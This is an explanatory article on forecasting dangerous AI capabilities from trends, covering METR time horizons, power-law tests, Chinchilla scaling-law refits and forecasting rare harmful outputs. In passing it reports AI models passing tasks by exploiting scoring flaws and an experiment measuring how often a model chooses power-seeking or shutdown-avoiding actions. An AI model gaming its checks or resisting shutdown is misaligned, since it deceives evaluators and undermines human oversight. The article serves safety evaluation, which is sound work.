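# The statistical evidence for extrapolating trends in dangerous AI capabilities

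## What it takes to forecast a dangerous capability from a trend

A dangerous capability is an ability of an AI system that could cause or enable severe harm, such as breaking into well-run computer networks without human help. Developers and governments test new models for these abilities. Many developers have also set capability thresholds, levels of ability at which they say the danger becomes unacceptable without new safeguards. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counted 12 companies that published or updated plans for managing such risks in 2025.

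*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review that grades these plans, quotes an earlier version of the one from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. For biological and similar weapons, Anthropic set the threshold at significantly helping people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, to obtain and use a weapon. For automated AI research, the threshold was the ability to do all the work of a remote, entry-level researcher at the company. In hacking, Anthropic was concerned about the ability to "significantly enhance or automate sophisticated destructive cyber attacks".

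Safeguards take time to build, so it helps to know in advance when a model will cross a dangerous capability threshold. Acting too early can entrench measures that do not work, as Bengio and colleagues point out, while waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed. Forecasters usually estimate the date by plotting the scores of successive frontier models (those among the most capable at their release), fitting a curve to the points and finding where it crosses the threshold.

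### Five claims in one forecast

Karnofsky, in *Are we "trending toward" transformative AI?*, compares this sort of forecast to heating water. There are no bubbles yet, but the temperature has gone from 70 to 150 degrees Fahrenheit, and at 212 the water will boil. If the first 80 degrees took eight minutes, the remaining 62 should take about six. That works because a thermometer measures a single quantity, the temperature has climbed steadily, the stove stays on and everyone knows the boiling point. A forecast of a dangerous capability needs the same things to be true of AI:

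1. The scores measure one thing, and the same thing in every model.
2. The path of the scores has the shape that the forecaster assumes.
3. The path will keep that shape beyond the last observation.
4. A known level on the same scale marks the danger.
5. The date follows from the other four claims by arithmetic.

Someone who gives each of the first four claims an 80% chance of being true, assuming the earlier ones are true, should put the chance that all four are true at about 41%. This differs from the chance that the dangerous capability arrives on time, because if a claim is false, the forecast loses its basis but the capability may still arrive earlier, later or, by luck, on the forecast date.

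Each claim needs a different kind of evidence. Whether scores measure one thing depends on the tests. The most prominent example is the time horizon, which is the length of task a model completes with a stated probability, usually 50%, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. The research non-profit METR times professionals on software tasks and finds the task length at which a model's fitted success rate crosses 50%. It publishes its estimates in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

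Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI ability has units of equal size, whereas one more degree Celsius always means the same amount hotter. For example, Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Their estimates of how hard each task is for AI hardly rise between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

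*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) interprets a seven-month doubling as AI systems becoming over three times more capable each year, and projects systems roughly 5,000 times more capable than GPT-4 by 2030. But the doubling is in the length of the tasks, and "three times more capable" has no clear meaning when equal multiples of task length are such unequal steps in capability. This problem affects forecasts of dates less, because they can be made entirely in hours, without reference to general capability. They still depend on the choice of scale, since a trend that is straight on one scale curves on another, and the forecaster has to bet on which scale the trend will stay straight. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that the horizons have grown exponentially so far.

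A trend is fitted only to past data, so evidence that it will continue has to come from elsewhere. That evidence comes mainly from the causes of progress, such as investment, chips and research, and from the record of earlier forecasts, which is thin. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, note that the field lacks resolved forecasts to calibrate against, and they want monitoring systems that can detect discontinuities as well as extrapolate. Bengio and colleagues think progress up to 2030 could plausibly slow, continue at its current pace or accelerate dramatically.

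Data on past scores cannot show what level of capability would be dangerous. That takes evidence about attackers, defenders and what people can do with a model's help. AI forecasting falls furthest short on this requirement. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gave Anthropic's plan 25% on whether its thresholds were quantitative. It found one threshold for automated research quite precise, but the plan did not indicate how the company would measure it, and the other thresholds had no numbers.

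### Three curves and the axes that straighten them

Most disputes over a trend's shape involve three curves. Two of them become straight lines on a logarithmic axis, where equal ratios take up equal space, so 1 to 10 is the same distance as 10 to 100.

| Curve | Formula | Straight when |
|---|---|---|
| Power law | y = a · x^b | both axes are logarithmic |
| Exponential | y = A · 2^(t/T) | only the vertical axis is logarithmic |
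| Logistic | y = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − m))) | the vertical axis shows log(y / (K − y)) |

In a power law, y = a · x^b, one quantity varies as a fixed power of another. Taking logarithms of both sides gives log y = log a + b · log x, so plotting log y against log x gives a straight line with slope b. Doubling x multiplies y by 2^b, whatever the value of x.

An exponential trend grows by a constant factor per unit of time. It can be written as y = A · 2^(t/T), where y is the level at time t, A is the level at time zero, and T is the doubling time in months. Taking logarithms to base 2 gives log₂ y = log₂ A + t/T, a straight line that rises by 1, or one doubling of y, every T months.

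A logistic curve is S-shaped, with a ceiling K, a rate r and a midpoint m, the time at which y reaches half the ceiling. Long before the midpoint, it is almost identical to the exponential K · e^(r(t − m)), so on a chart with a logarithmic vertical axis it starts out straight, then bends towards the horizontal. It is straight throughout only on the special axis in the table, which you can draw only if you already know the ceiling.

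The bend in a logistic curve becomes visible late. The ratio of the logistic to the exponential it resembles at the start is exactly 1 − y/K, where y is the logistic's current value and K is its ceiling. The logistic is therefore 10% below the exponential at a tenth of the ceiling and 50% below at half the ceiling. If a single measurement could be wrong by a factor of two, it cannot reveal the bend before the halfway point, though many measurements together can reveal it earlier.

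The same data points can support different curves. METR reports that an exponential fitted its horizons for models from early 2019 to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola (which reaches infinity at a finite date). *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) fits an S-curve to METR's horizons, and also proposes modeling AI capability as the product of two S-curves, one for the base language model and one for reasoning. METR rejects a logistic (S-shaped) curve because growth has shown no sign of slowing, and adds that when the data cover only the left side of the S, small differences in the data produce very different ceilings. The second point seems stronger, because growth would also show no slowdown early in a logistic curve, whereas an unstable ceiling makes the curve useless for forecasting a date even if it is the true one.

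### From computation to calendar time

Many claims about AI progress are power laws in computation and don't include dates. Bengio and colleagues describe scaling laws as predictable relationships between a model's size, the computation used to train it and its performance. These relationships have held across six orders of magnitude of model size, but they are inferred from past behaviour and may fail at levels of computation higher than any tried so far.

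A power law in computation becomes an exponential in time if computation itself grows exponentially. Suppose that a score y depends on training computation C as y = a · C^b, and that computation doubles every D months, so that C = C₀ · 2^(t/D). Substituting the second formula into the first gives

y = a · C₀^b · 2^(bt/D).

The part before the power of 2 is constant, so the score grows exponentially with doubling time T = D/b. If computation doubles every six months and b is one half, the score doubles every twelve months.

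*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* estimates that frontier training computation doubled every five to six months between 2010 and 2024. If computation alone had driven a seven-month doubling of the time horizon, the exponent b would have to lie between about 0.7 and 0.86. But developers also find better algorithms, which get more out of the same hardware. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses the term effective compute for the product of training computation and these algorithmic gains. Bengio and colleagues cite estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves about threefold a year, with a possible range of twofold to sixfold. If efficiency triples each year and computation doubles every five and a half months, effective compute doubles about every 3.2 months, and the exponent that fits the same seven-month trend drops to about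 0.46. The exponent is about 0.54 if efficiency improves twofold a year and 0.36 if it improves sixfold. These figures are rough, but they show that the exponent depends heavily on what one counts as the input.

The trend over time can change even if the power law holds. If the doubling time of computation lengthens from six months to twelve, the doubling time of the score doubles too. Bengio and colleagues think that chip production is unlikely to slow the growth of computation before 2030, but that nobody knows whether the investment will continue.

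Any two quantities that grow exponentially over the same years form a power law when plotted against each other, whether or not one causes the other. Eliminating t from the two formulas leaves y proportional to C^(D/T). If the scores of successive frontier models fall on a neat line when plotted against computation, the two could therefore be growing exponentially for unrelated reasons. Comparing models from the same date that used widely different amounts of computation is a better test of whether computation raises scores.

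### Two kinds of interval

A confidence interval expresses uncertainty about a quantity estimated from data, such as the slope of a trend or the time horizon of a particular model. A 95% interval comes from a procedure that, if repeated many times with fresh data, would capture the true value about 95% of the time. For example, METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% time horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). The interval is wide because the model was close to the limit of what the test could measure, and the test had few long tasks.

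A prediction interval is a range meant to contain a future observation, such as the horizon of a model that hasn't been trained yet. It is wider than the confidence interval for the fitted line because individual models would scatter around the line even if we knew its exact position. More data can shrink the confidence interval almost to nothing but cannot remove this scatter.

A threshold forecast usually concerns a future observation. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) extrapolates a combined index of many tests to October 2028 and converts the result into a time horizon of 17 weeks, with a 95% range from 2.6 to 30 weeks. The paper labels this range "CI", which usually means confidence interval, although the quantity lies in the future, so readers may need to check which sources of error the range includes. The paper also warns that its naive forecast would be inaccurate if the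 drivers of the trend changed. Confidence intervals and prediction intervals both assume that the curve has the right shape and will continue.

### Working out the date

Once a forecaster has accepted the other claims, the date takes one line of algebra. If the present level is h and the doubling time is T, the level after t months is h · 2^(t/T). Setting this equal to the threshold L and solving for t gives

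date = now + T × log₂(L / h).

The logarithm counts the doublings that remain, and T says how long each one takes.

If the present level is 16 hours and the threshold is 167 hours, which is one month of a 2,000-hour working year, the threshold is 10.4 times the present level, or about 3.4 doublings away. The trend would cross it in about 12 months at a doubling time of 3.6 months, and in about 24 months at a doubling time of 7 months. The 16-hour figure is the point above which METR calls measurements with its Time Horizon 1.1 set of tasks unreliable, not the level of today's frontier. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds in its full title that those capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The one-month threshold is a round number that METR used in its original 2025 forecast, and nobody has shown that danger begins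 there.

In this formula, an error in the doubling time changes the predicted wait by the same proportion. An error of a factor of two in the present level or the threshold moves the predicted date by one doubling time, however long the wait is.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) re-estimated the doubling time and the time horizons from METR's data, allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis, which would shift the example's 12-month forecast by at most a little over one month and its 24-month forecast by at most a little over two. The horizons were much less certain. A systematic error as large as the spread between individual people would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If the threshold is a month of true working time, that error would shift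 the forecast by 1.2 doublings, or about four months at the faster pace and more than eight at the slower one.

The same arithmetic also gives the level expected on a chosen date. In January 2026 the longest measured horizon was about five hours. Cotra reasoned that a little less than two doublings a year would bring it to somewhat under 20 hours by December, then raised the median forecast to 24 hours in case the pace had increased. Weeks later, Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of 12 hours, only two and a half months after the release of the previous record-holder. With a seven-month doubling time, the horizon would grow by about a third of a doubling in that period, but the two estimates are one and a quarter doublings apart. Cotra concluded that the forecast had been much too conservative. Taken alone, the jump is weak evidence of a faster trend, because the lower end of the new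 model's confidence interval, 5.3 hours, is barely above the old record.

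## How a claimed power law is tested

The usual evidence for a power law is that points fall along a straight line on logarithmic axes. This is weak evidence, and Clauset, Shalizi and Newman (2007) set out a stricter test in *Power-Law Distributions in Empirical Data*. They designed it for the sizes of events, such as earthquakes or power cuts. Most claims about AI instead concern a curve fitted to points, with one point per model, so only part of the test applies to them.

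### Estimating the exponent

In a power-law distribution, the probability density at size x is proportional to x^−α for all sizes above some minimum, x_min. The exponent α usually lies between 2 and 3. Among events above the minimum, the share of size x or larger is (x / x_min)^−(α − 1). At α = 2.5, one such event in a thousand is at least 100 times the minimum size.

Researchers traditionally estimated α by drawing a histogram on two logarithmic axes and fitting a straight line to it. Clauset and colleagues tried this on 10,000 artificial values with a true exponent of 2.5. The fits gave exponents between about 1.2 and 1.5, with stated errors far too small to account for the difference. One weakness is that a bar holding a single event can count as much as a bar holding thousands.

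Clauset and colleagues use maximum likelihood instead, which means choosing the exponent that makes the observed data most probable. For n events of sizes x₁ to xₙ, the logarithm of that probability is, apart from a term that does not depend on α,

n · ln(α − 1) − α · Σ ln(xᵢ / x_min).

This is highest where n / (α − 1) equals the sum of the logarithms, which gives the estimate

α̂ = 1 + n / Σ ln(xᵢ / x_min).

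On the continuous version of the artificial data, this formula recovered 2.50.

The standard error of the estimate is approximately (α − 1)/√n. At α = 2.5 it is 0.30 for 25 events and 0.15 for 100. With 25 events, a 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.9 to 3.1. The share of events at least 100 times the minimum size is 1.6% at the low end of that interval and 0.006% at the high end, a 250-fold difference. With 100 events the difference is still about 16-fold. These figures assume that the power law is correct and that x_min is known.

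The cut-off x_min is rarely known, because most real quantities follow a power law only in their upper tail, if at all. If the cut-off is too low, events that don't follow the power law distort the estimated exponent, and if it is too high, the fit discards usable data. Clauset and colleagues try each possible cut-off, fit the exponent to the events above it, and measure the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance, which is the largest difference, across all sizes, between the observed share of events up to that size and the share the fitted power law predicts. They keep the cut-off with the smallest distance.

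The cut-off can exclude almost all of a data set. Of 203,785 wildfires on US federal land, only 521 were above the chosen cut-off. In a deliberately difficult trial with artificial data, the method needed about 1,000 events above the true cut-off to estimate it accurately.

### Testing the fit and its rivals

These steps produce a best-fitting power law for any data, including data that follow some other distribution. The next step is a goodness-of-fit test, which asks whether the data could plausibly have come from the fitted power law. It works by simulation:

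1. Generate many artificial data sets that follow the fitted power law above the cut-off and resemble the real data below it.
2. Fit a new power law to each artificial data set, and measure its Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance from its own fit.
3. Count the share of artificial data sets that lie further from their fits than the real data lie from theirs. This share is the p-value.

About 2,500 simulations give a p-value accurate to two decimal places. Clauset and colleagues reject the power law if the p-value is 0.1 or less. The power law therefore passes the test when the p-value is high, whereas in most scientific papers researchers hope for a low one. Passing only means that the test found no conflict between the power law and the data, and tests on small samples rarely find one.

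Clauset and colleagues drew 100 values from each of three distributions: a power law, an exponential and a lognormal (in which the logarithm of the size follows a bell curve). All three samples looked roughly straight on log-log axes. At that sample size, the average p-value was above 0.1 for all three, so the test could not distinguish them. The test rejected a power law for the exponential and lognormal data only when the samples were larger.

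A lognormal looks so straight on log-log axes because its slope changes slowly with size. The slope of its density at size x is −1 − (ln x − μ)/σ², where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the logarithm. With Clauset and colleagues' values, μ = 0.3 and σ = 2, the slope is −1.6 at their minimum size of 15 and −2.2 at 150. Of 100 values above that minimum, only about 8 would exceed 150, too few to reveal the bend. A high r², the share of variance that a fitted line accounts for, does not establish a power law, because a straight line can also score well on data that follow another curve.

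The last step is therefore to compare the power law with specific alternatives, using the likelihood ratio. This is the probability of the data under the best-fitting power law divided by their probability under the best-fitting alternative. Its logarithm is positive if the power law fits better and negative if the alternative does. Chance can flip the sign, so the analyst uses a second p-value to judge whether the difference is large enough to trust. If it isn't, the analyst should conclude that the data are insufficient to choose between the two. In trials on artificial data, choosing by the sign alone often gave the wrong distribution, while also using the p-value cut the errors to a few per thousand.

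Clauset and colleagues applied the whole procedure to 24 data sets suspected of following power laws. Seven failed the goodness-of-fit test and 17 passed. After the comparison with rival distributions, they rated only one of the 24 "good".

| Support for a power law | Data sets |
|---|---|
| Good: it fits, and no rival is plausible | Word frequencies in *Moby Dick* |
| Moderate: it fits, but so do rivals | Bird sightings, blackouts, book sales, cities, religions, wars, citations, mathematicians' papers, protein interactions, terrorist attacks |
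| Only with a cut-off, beyond which large events become much rarer | Wildfires, solar flares, earthquakes, surnames, web hits, web links, internet connections, phone calls, email address books, mammal species per genus |
| None | Web file sizes, personal wealth, a bacterium's metabolic network |

Solar flares had a p-value of 1.00, the highest possible, yet a power law with a cut-off fitted the data clearly better. The two curves agree for most flares and differ for the largest. Comparing the fits could not exclude the lognormal for any data set except web file sizes. With 59 blackouts and 39 religions large enough to be included in the fits, it could not firmly exclude even an exponential, whose tail is far thinner. The choice of curve may not matter for summarising past events, but Clauset and colleagues warn that curves the data cannot distinguish can give enormously different predictions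 of rare, very large events.

### Sizes of events and curves through points

The procedure could test whether the financial losses from 500 hacking incidents on an insurer's list follow a power law in their tail, because those losses form a distribution. A chart that plots the performance of 50 AI models against their training computation instead shows a relationship between two quantities, and the developer chose the amount of computation. A power law here is a claim about how performance changes with computation, so the number of models at each level of computation is irrelevant. The same applies to a capability trend, where the horizontal axis shows release dates.

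The formulas for α̂ and its standard error therefore do not apply to AI scaling laws or capability trends. Nor does the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance, or the rule of thumb from Clauset and colleagues that about 50 observations suffice for a reliable exponent. For a straight line through points on logarithmic axes, the standard error of the slope is approximately

s / (√n · s_x),

where s is the typical vertical scatter around the line and s_x is the standard deviation of the points' horizontal positions. Doubling the horizontal spread of the points improves the slope as much as quadrupling their number. The formula assumes independent errors and a line that really is straight, and a prediction interval for a new point is wider still.

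Clauset and colleagues' criticism of least-squares fitting does not carry over either, at least in its original form, because it concerned lines fitted to histograms of event sizes. Least squares is a reasonable way to fit a line through points if the errors are independent and about equally large on the scale in use. Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer (2025) caution in *(Mis)Fitting*, a survey of AI scaling laws, that taking logarithms changes the errors and exaggerates those at small values.

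Three habits do carry over. The first is testing the fit, again by simulation. The analyst generates artificial points around the fitted curve, refits the curve to them, and checks whether the real points lie farther from their curve than the artificial points usually lie from theirs. The analyst needs to know how noisy a single point is, because otherwise any misfit could be attributed to noise. Training the same model several times with different random seeds would provide an estimate, but that is expensive. In the data studied in *Ambiguous Fits* (Mlodozeniec and Frei, 2026), each point comes from a single training run.

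Rival curves can also be compared for capability trends, as METR did when it compared an exponential with a straight line and a hyperbola for its time horizons. The data should also cover a wide range, since two curves that nearly coincide over a factor of ten may separate over a factor of a thousand. Even then, no test on past data can detect a bend that comes later, as in a broken scaling law, whose slope changes at some scale.

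### The Chinchilla scaling law

The most influential AI scaling law comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained more than 400 language models with up to about 16 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), then used the results to design a larger model called Chinchilla. They measured the loss, which is how badly a model predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word. Their formula is

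L(N, D) = E + A / N^α + B / D^β,

where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The exponents α and β describe how fast the loss falls, and this α is unrelated to the exponent of a distribution. The floor, E, is the loss that even an ideal model would have, because nobody can predict text perfectly. An earlier law, from Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, had no floor. It made the loss proportional to computation raised to the power −0.052, so that with enough computation the loss would approach zero.

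Hoffmann and colleagues asked how to divide a fixed amount of computation, C, between a bigger model and more data. Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes about 6ND operations, so D = C/(6N). Substituting this into the formula and minimising the loss gives a best model size proportional to C^(β/(α + β)). If α and β are equal, this exponent is one half, and model size and data should grow at the same rate.

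Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, tried to replicate the fit. They did not have the original data, so they recovered 245 training runs from the position and colour of the dots in a published chart, then set aside five outliers. Their estimates differed from the published ones:

| Quantity | Hoffmann and colleagues | Besiroglu and colleagues (standard error) |
|---|---|---|
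| Floor, E | 1.69 | 1.82 (0.03) |
| Model exponent, α | 0.339 | 0.348 (0.02) |
| Data exponent, β | 0.285 | 0.366 (0.02) |
| Exponent for the best model size, β/(α + β) | 0.454 | 0.513 (0.02) |
| Implied tokens per parameter for Chinchilla's computation | about 70 | about 20 |

The published confidence interval for the exponent of the best model size ran from 0.454 to 0.455. The refit gave a standard error of 0.018, which makes an 80% interval about 0.05 wide, or 50 times as wide as the published one. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the number of observations, so an interval as narrow as the original would require 2,500 times as much data as the refit used, or about 600,000 training runs. Hoffmann and colleagues probably had fewer than 500.

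One of the original paper's lead authors confirmed the cause. The fitting program had averaged the errors over the data points instead of summing them, which made the numbers so small that the program stopped before finding the best fit. It also stopped too soon when computing the confidence interval by bootstrapping, which draws new data sets at random from the original one and refits the curve to each. The refits agreed closely because they had barely moved from their starting values, so their agreement did not show how precise the data were.

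*Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) describes a new extraction of the data from the same chart, which gave an interval about 0.045 wide, close to that of Besiroglu and colleagues. The narrow interval reappeared when each refit started from the finished fit instead of from a new search.

The corrected fit still supports the original paper's practical advice to train on about 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio used for Chinchilla. The paper's two other methods had already pointed to about the same ratio. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, found that the original paper's parameter counts differed by up to 15.2% from those implied by its descriptions of the models. Refitting with either set of counts still gave a ratio of about 20.

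Schaeffer and colleagues then deliberately distorted the parameter counts. Multiplying every count by the same number barely changed the exponent α, but adding the same number to every count did change it, because a constant alters a small model's count by a much larger percentage than a large model's. Adding or subtracting up to about 40 million parameters, nearly the size of the smallest model, produced values of α from 0.20 to 0.48. The best ratio of tokens to parameters then changed as computation grew, so an error that seems harmless at the scale of the experiments can greatly affect a long extrapolation.

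### Good fits that give different forecasts

Forecasting a loss from computation is harder than choosing a ratio of tokens to parameters, because the forecast depends heavily on the floor, E. If developers always use the best ratio, the formula reduces to L = E + K / C^γ, where K is a constant and γ = αβ/(α + β). With the values from Besiroglu and colleagues, γ is about 0.18. On log-log axes, the curve falls with a slope of 0.070 where the loss is 3.0 and 0.031 where it is 2.2. Computation increases 560-fold between those two points, so noisy data from a narrower range could easily look like a straight line.

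Solving the formula for computation gives the amount needed to reach a target loss L, which is proportional to (L − E)^(−1/γ), or roughly (L − E)^−5.6. A 10% error in L − E, the distance between the target and the floor, changes the required computation by about 70%.

Mlodozeniec and Frei measured how large such ambiguities are in practice. They fitted the Chinchilla formula to four real sets of scaling data by the standard procedure, which starts a search from many initial guesses and keeps the best result. They then looked for other fits that matched the data at least as well. At 300 times the largest training computation in the data, the most optimistic and most pessimistic of these fits differed in the computation needed for a given loss by a factor of 14 to 146, depending on the data set. If training computation doubles every five and a half months, those factors correspond to about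 21 months and more than three years of growth.

These differences are between extreme fits, so they do not show how likely each forecast is. Part of the spread comes from poor searches for the best fit, since the standard fits had errors 2% to 180% above the lowest possible. But better searching does not always remove the spread. On artificial data, two fits with errors within 1% of the lowest possible still gave estimates of computation that differed by a factor of 75.

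Some choices made before the curve is fitted affect the forecast. Li and colleagues refitted scaling laws to the recovered Chinchilla data, another group's models and models of their own, changing one choice at a time. The estimated best ratio at large scales was below 18 tokens per parameter when they kept only training runs with ratios of at most 18, and above 22 when they kept only runs with ratios of at least 22. Both subsets left out the ratio of 20 that Hoffmann and colleagues recommend. The estimate also changed a great deal when they dropped the largest models, and when they used a single learning rate (the size of the adjustments during training) for models of every size.

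The search's starting values also mattered. On the recovered Chinchilla data, a search that started at the published values ended close to them, but a search from 4,500 starting points found a better fit. The choice of what to minimise, such as squared or absolute errors, mattered somewhat less.

Such choices have led to contradictory advice. Kaplan and colleagues concluded that data should grow as model size to the power 0.74, so a model 100 times as large would need about 30 times as much data. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that it would need about 100 times as much. According to Li and colleagues, later researchers reproduced both answers by changing the learning-rate schedule, other training settings and the way they counted parameters.

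Readers often cannot check these choices. Of the 51 papers that Li and colleagues surveyed, 45 gave a quantified scaling law, but only 28 described how they fitted the curve and 19 provided the code for the analysis. Among the papers that stated their number of data points, most had fewer than 50. Most papers reported no meaningful validation of their law, and those that did mainly checked whether it predicted the loss of larger models. That check is stronger evidence than a high r², because the larger models were not used to choose the curve.

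A scaling law for loss predicts how well a model will predict text. Someone forecasting dangerous capabilities must also work out how that relates to what the model can do.

### Forecasting rare outputs from the tail

One safety question does concern the tail of a distribution. A developer may test a model on a thousand queries before release, while users may send it billions, so an output too rare to appear in the test could appear many times in use. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tried to predict such outputs from small tests.

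Language models choose their words partly at random, so each query has some probability of producing a harmful output. Jones and colleagues call this the query's elicitation probability, and their method depends on measuring it. A query that has yielded only refusals might still have an elicitation probability of one in a million. Small probabilities also add up across queries, so if 100,000 queries each have a one in 100,000 chance of producing a harmful output, the chance of getting at least one is about 63%.

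The most dangerous queries matter most, and extreme value theory describes how the largest of many random draws behaves. Under fairly general conditions, the distribution of the maximum approaches one of three shapes as the number of draws grows. Jones and colleagues assume the one known as the Gumbel distribution. They convert each elicitation probability p into a score, −log(−log p), which rises with p. If the Gumbel assumption holds, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls along a straight line at high scores. The score that one query in n exceeds is then

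score = k · log n + c,

where k and c are constants. They estimate both from the ten highest scores in the test and extend the line to larger n. Converting the score back into a probability gives

−log p = e^−c · n^−k,

so −log p is a power law in the number of queries.

Suppose that the most dangerous query in 100 has a 10⁻⁸ probability of producing a harmful output, and the most dangerous in 1,000 has a probability of 10⁻⁴. If p is this probability, a tenfold increase in queries has halved −log p. If the power law continues, the most dangerous query in 10,000 will have a probability of 10⁻², and the most dangerous in 100,000 will have a probability of one in ten. A test of 1,000 queries would probably produce no harmful output, but the probabilities measured in it would already indicate the risk at larger scales.

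Jones and colleagues tried this on harmful information about 19 chemical and biological substances, using four Claude models and 100,000 queries per substance. From test sets of 100 to 1,000 queries, they forecast the highest elicitation probability in separate deployment sets of 10,000 to 90,000 queries, then compared the forecast with the measured value. They also made forecasts with a simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten.

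The tail method was within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time. This rose to 86% when 900 queries were used to forecast 90,000. The method's average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, compared with 2.4 orders for the simpler method. Since most forecasts were within a factor of ten, an average that high means the worst misses were very large. Many of them may matter little, because the average error in the probability was below 0.02. The tail method underestimated the danger in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the simpler method. This difference is important because an underestimate could lead a developer to release an unsafe model.

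The tail method's advantage was larger for the share of queries whose probability exceeds a set level, such as one half. Its average error was about 0.8 orders of magnitude, compared with 3.3 to 4.0 for the simpler method. The maximum of many draws from a bell curve also approaches a Gumbel distribution, so this comparison mainly shows the value of fitting the tail directly and does not test the Gumbel shape against the other two.

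In a second experiment, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered multiple-choice questions about actions such as seeking power or avoiding shutdown. Jones and colleagues varied the instructions that set up the model for a particular job, and forecast the highest probability of a bad choice. The average error was 0.05 for the tail method and 0.12 for the simpler one. Developers most need a forecast for questions where no instructions in the test had pushed the probability above one half. On individual questions of this kind, the errors were closer, at 0.14 for the tail method and 0.18 for the simpler one.

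A tail method suits this problem because the developer can measure hundreds of separate queries and check the forecast against thousands more. But a line through ten points is sensitive to which queries are in the test. The experiments also covered at most a thousandfold increase in scale, far short of billions of queries. The test and deployment queries came from the same source, whereas real attackers change their queries when the first ones fail. Jones and colleagues suggest updating the forecast with data from actual use, which would help if attackers change slowly. Because n counts queries to one model, a developer would have to repeat the measurements for each new model.

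## What each data point measures

Each dot on METR's chart of time horizons summarises at least about a thousand attempts by one model at some 230 tasks. Converting those passes and failures into a time horizon in hours requires human timings, a fitted curve and several judgement calls, each of which can introduce error.

### From passes and failures to hours

The Time Horizon 1.1 suite has 228 tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, grouped into about 80 families of similar tasks. The shortest take a person about a second, and none takes more than 30 hours. Each task is self-contained, and a program scores each attempt as a pass or a fail.

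METR pays skilled professionals, with about five years of relevant experience on average, to do the tasks as quickly as they can. The recorded length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times. One very slow attempt raises this less than it would raise an ordinary average. Nguyen and Fithian report that 29% of the tasks have no valid human timing, so METR uses an expert's estimate instead. The professionals also start each task without prior context. METR therefore compares a two-hour task to two hours of work by a new hire or a freelancer, since an employee who already knew the project would usually be faster.

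The AI model then attempts each task, usually six to eight times. Reviewers check for runs that passed by exploiting a flaw in the scoring, and correct the results. Finally, METR fits a logistic curve that relates the probability of success, p, to the human time for the task, t:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β).

When a task's length t equals h, the probability of success p is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The slope, β, describes how quickly p falls as tasks get longer. The odds of success, p/(1 − p), equal (h/t)^β, so doubling a task's length divides the odds by 2^β.

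METR estimates h and β separately for each model by maximum likelihood, without using release dates. Each task in a family of n tasks gets a weight of 1/√n, so a family of 16 similar tasks counts as much as four unrelated tasks.

The same curve gives the horizon for any other success rate. Solving the formula for t gives

t = h · ((1 − p)/p)^(1/β),

which at 80% is h divided by 4^(1/β). For example, tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, quotes METR's results for GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%. With a slope of 0.8, 4^(1/0.8) is about 5.7, and dividing 137 minutes by 5.7 gives 24 minutes, close to the published figure. A slope of 1 would have given 34 minutes, and a slope of 0.6 about 14.

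The 50% and 80% horizons come from the same two-parameter curve, so the 80% horizon is not an independent check on the 50% horizon. METR warns that better performance on the hardest tasks can even lower a model's 80% horizon, because it flattens the whole curve.

The formula would put GPT-5's 99% horizon at about 26 seconds, but METR does not publish such figures. METR estimates that measuring them would take about 300 highly varied tasks in each range of lengths, with almost none of them broken. If 2% of the tasks were broken, even a perfect model would score only 98%, and its 99% horizon would come out as zero.

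The 50% in a 50% horizon is an average across tasks, and a model's chance of success on a particular task of that length can be far from even. On tasks of between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Across all models, Nguyen and Fithian found that 83% of sets of repeated attempts consisted entirely of successes or entirely of failures, whereas METR's type of curve would predict about 60% if attempts were independent.

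Repeated attempts at the same task are correlated, so they add less information than the same number of independent attempts. If the correlation were 0.5, eight attempts would provide as much information as 8 / (1 + 7 × 0.5), or about 1.8, independent ones. Adding tasks improves the estimate much more than adding attempts.

METR computes its confidence intervals with a three-stage bootstrap that resamples task families, then tasks within each family, then attempts at each task. It refits the horizon to each resample, and the middle 95% of these estimates form the interval. Resampling whole families matters because a model that can do one task in a family can often do the others, so treating those tasks as independent evidence would make the interval too narrow.

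### Errors in the curve and the timings

In March 2026, METR removed a penalty on β² that had been included in the fit by mistake and had made every curve too shallow. A strong model passes most of the tasks, so its 50% point is near the long end of the suite, and a shallower curve moves that point to even longer tasks. A weak model's point moves to shorter tasks instead. The correction lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%, or about a third of a doubling, and changed earlier ones less. The mistake had made the trend look slightly too steep.

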